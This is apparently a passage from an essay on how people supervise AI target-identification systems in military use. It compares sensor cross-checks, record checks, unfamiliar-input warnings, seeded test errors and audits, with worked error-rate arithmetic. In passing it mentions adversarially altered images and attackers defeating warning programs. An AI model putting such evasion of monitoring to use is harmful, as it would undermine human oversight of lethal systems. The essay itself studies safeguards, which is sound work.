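The experiments on heatmaps mostly support his view. But designers and operators cannot be separated completely. The experiment with huskies and wolves suggests that explanations could help to train operators even if they are useless in combat. An explanation can also help during an operation if it lets the operator check the machine's answer, for instance by showing the part of the image that contains the supposed gun barrel.

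Wood's claim that most military AI is simple is less convincing now. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that the Maven Smart System now uses large language models, including Claude and xAI's Grok. These models are much harder to explain than a program that tracks heat or radar signals.

### A second sensor

A second sensor can provide independent evidence. Take the 1,000 identifications again, and suppose a radar's output conflicts with the camera classifier's on 16 of the 20 errors and 49 of the 980 correct identifications. If the supervisor examines only these 65 cases, and still catches 75% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct identifications, the result is 12 errors caught and about 5 false rejections. Checking every image would catch 3 more errors but add 93 false rejections.

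This works only if the two sensors rarely fail together. Running a second classifier on the same photograph is a weaker check, because both classifiers may respond to the same misleading pattern. Decoys can also fool independent sensors. A metal dummy with a heater inside may look like a tank on camera, radar and infrared, and the supervisor may mistake it for one too.

### Automated cross-checks

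Software can compare an identification with records that the classifier did not use, such as flight plans, maps or lists of hospitals. This can expose mistakes that no picture would show, including a military label on a building publicly listed as a school. The software can check every target, not only those that look odd.

The records used for a cross-check need to be current and independent of the classifier. If a database already contains the classifier's output, a program that checks the label against that database will find only the same label. A mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong, so someone still has to investigate. If the cross-check raises more alarms than people can investigate, the investigators will be short of time instead of the supervisor.

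### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A program can measure how much a new image differs from the training images and warn the supervisor when the difference is large. It could flag desert images before the model trained on forests misidentifies a vehicle in one. Such warnings can direct attention to the right cases, as in the apartment-price experiment.

Warning programs are less suited to detecting imperceptible alterations. The altered school bus image differs very little from an ordinary photograph of a bus, and an attacker who knows about the warning program can try to defeat it too. Warnings may also come too often. If a unit moves from a forest to a desert, the program may flag every image as unfamiliar, and the supervisor learns that the whole deployment is risky but not which label to doubt. The sensible response then is to restrict the system until engineers have tested it in the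 desert. The directive's monitoring requirement is meant to identify such changes.

### Seeded test errors

An organization can insert known errors among the real outputs to see whether supervisors catch them. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a military unit added 50 false labels to the 1,000 identifications, errors would make up 6.7% of the labels the supervisor saw instead of 2%, which might keep him or her more alert. But the rare-target effect is hard to reduce, so the main benefit may be measuring how often supervisors catch errors. A supervisor who rejects 30 of the 50 has a hit rate of about 60% on errors of that kind.

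The result depends on which errors the organization inserts. Supervisors who catch every bus labelled "tank" may still miss an ambulance labelled "military truck". To measure how well supervisors catch plausible inhuman errors, testers would need to include images altered to produce believable wrong labels. They would also have to ensure that no seeded target could reach a live weapon. That is much easier in exercises or when reviewing target lists than with a supervised weapon in action, which would attack if the supervisor missed a test error.

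### Auditing afterwards

An audit can reveal patterns that no supervisor could see in single cases, though it cannot prevent the attacks it examines. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 identifications came from a desert, and 12 of the 20 errors were among them. The error rate is then 12% in the desert and 0.9% elsewhere. A supervisor who saw those errors over several months might never connect them. An auditor who checked 50 randomly chosen identifications from each group would expect to find 6 errors in the desert sample and probably none or one in the other. The military could stop using the system in deserts before anyone worked out which feature had caused the errors.

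The directive calls for collecting data after a weapon's initial operational tests and for systems that engineers can reprogram quickly to correct unintended behaviour. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But people can only report incidents they notice, so incident reports cannot replace a random sample.

Auditors also need to establish what each object was. A hospital can often learn this from later tests, while an army may have only wreckage in territory it does not control. Keeping the original images and sensor data would help, as would information from people on the ground. The sample also has to include identifications that supervisors rejected, so that the audit can count false rejections, and images in which the system marked nothing, so that it can count missed targets.
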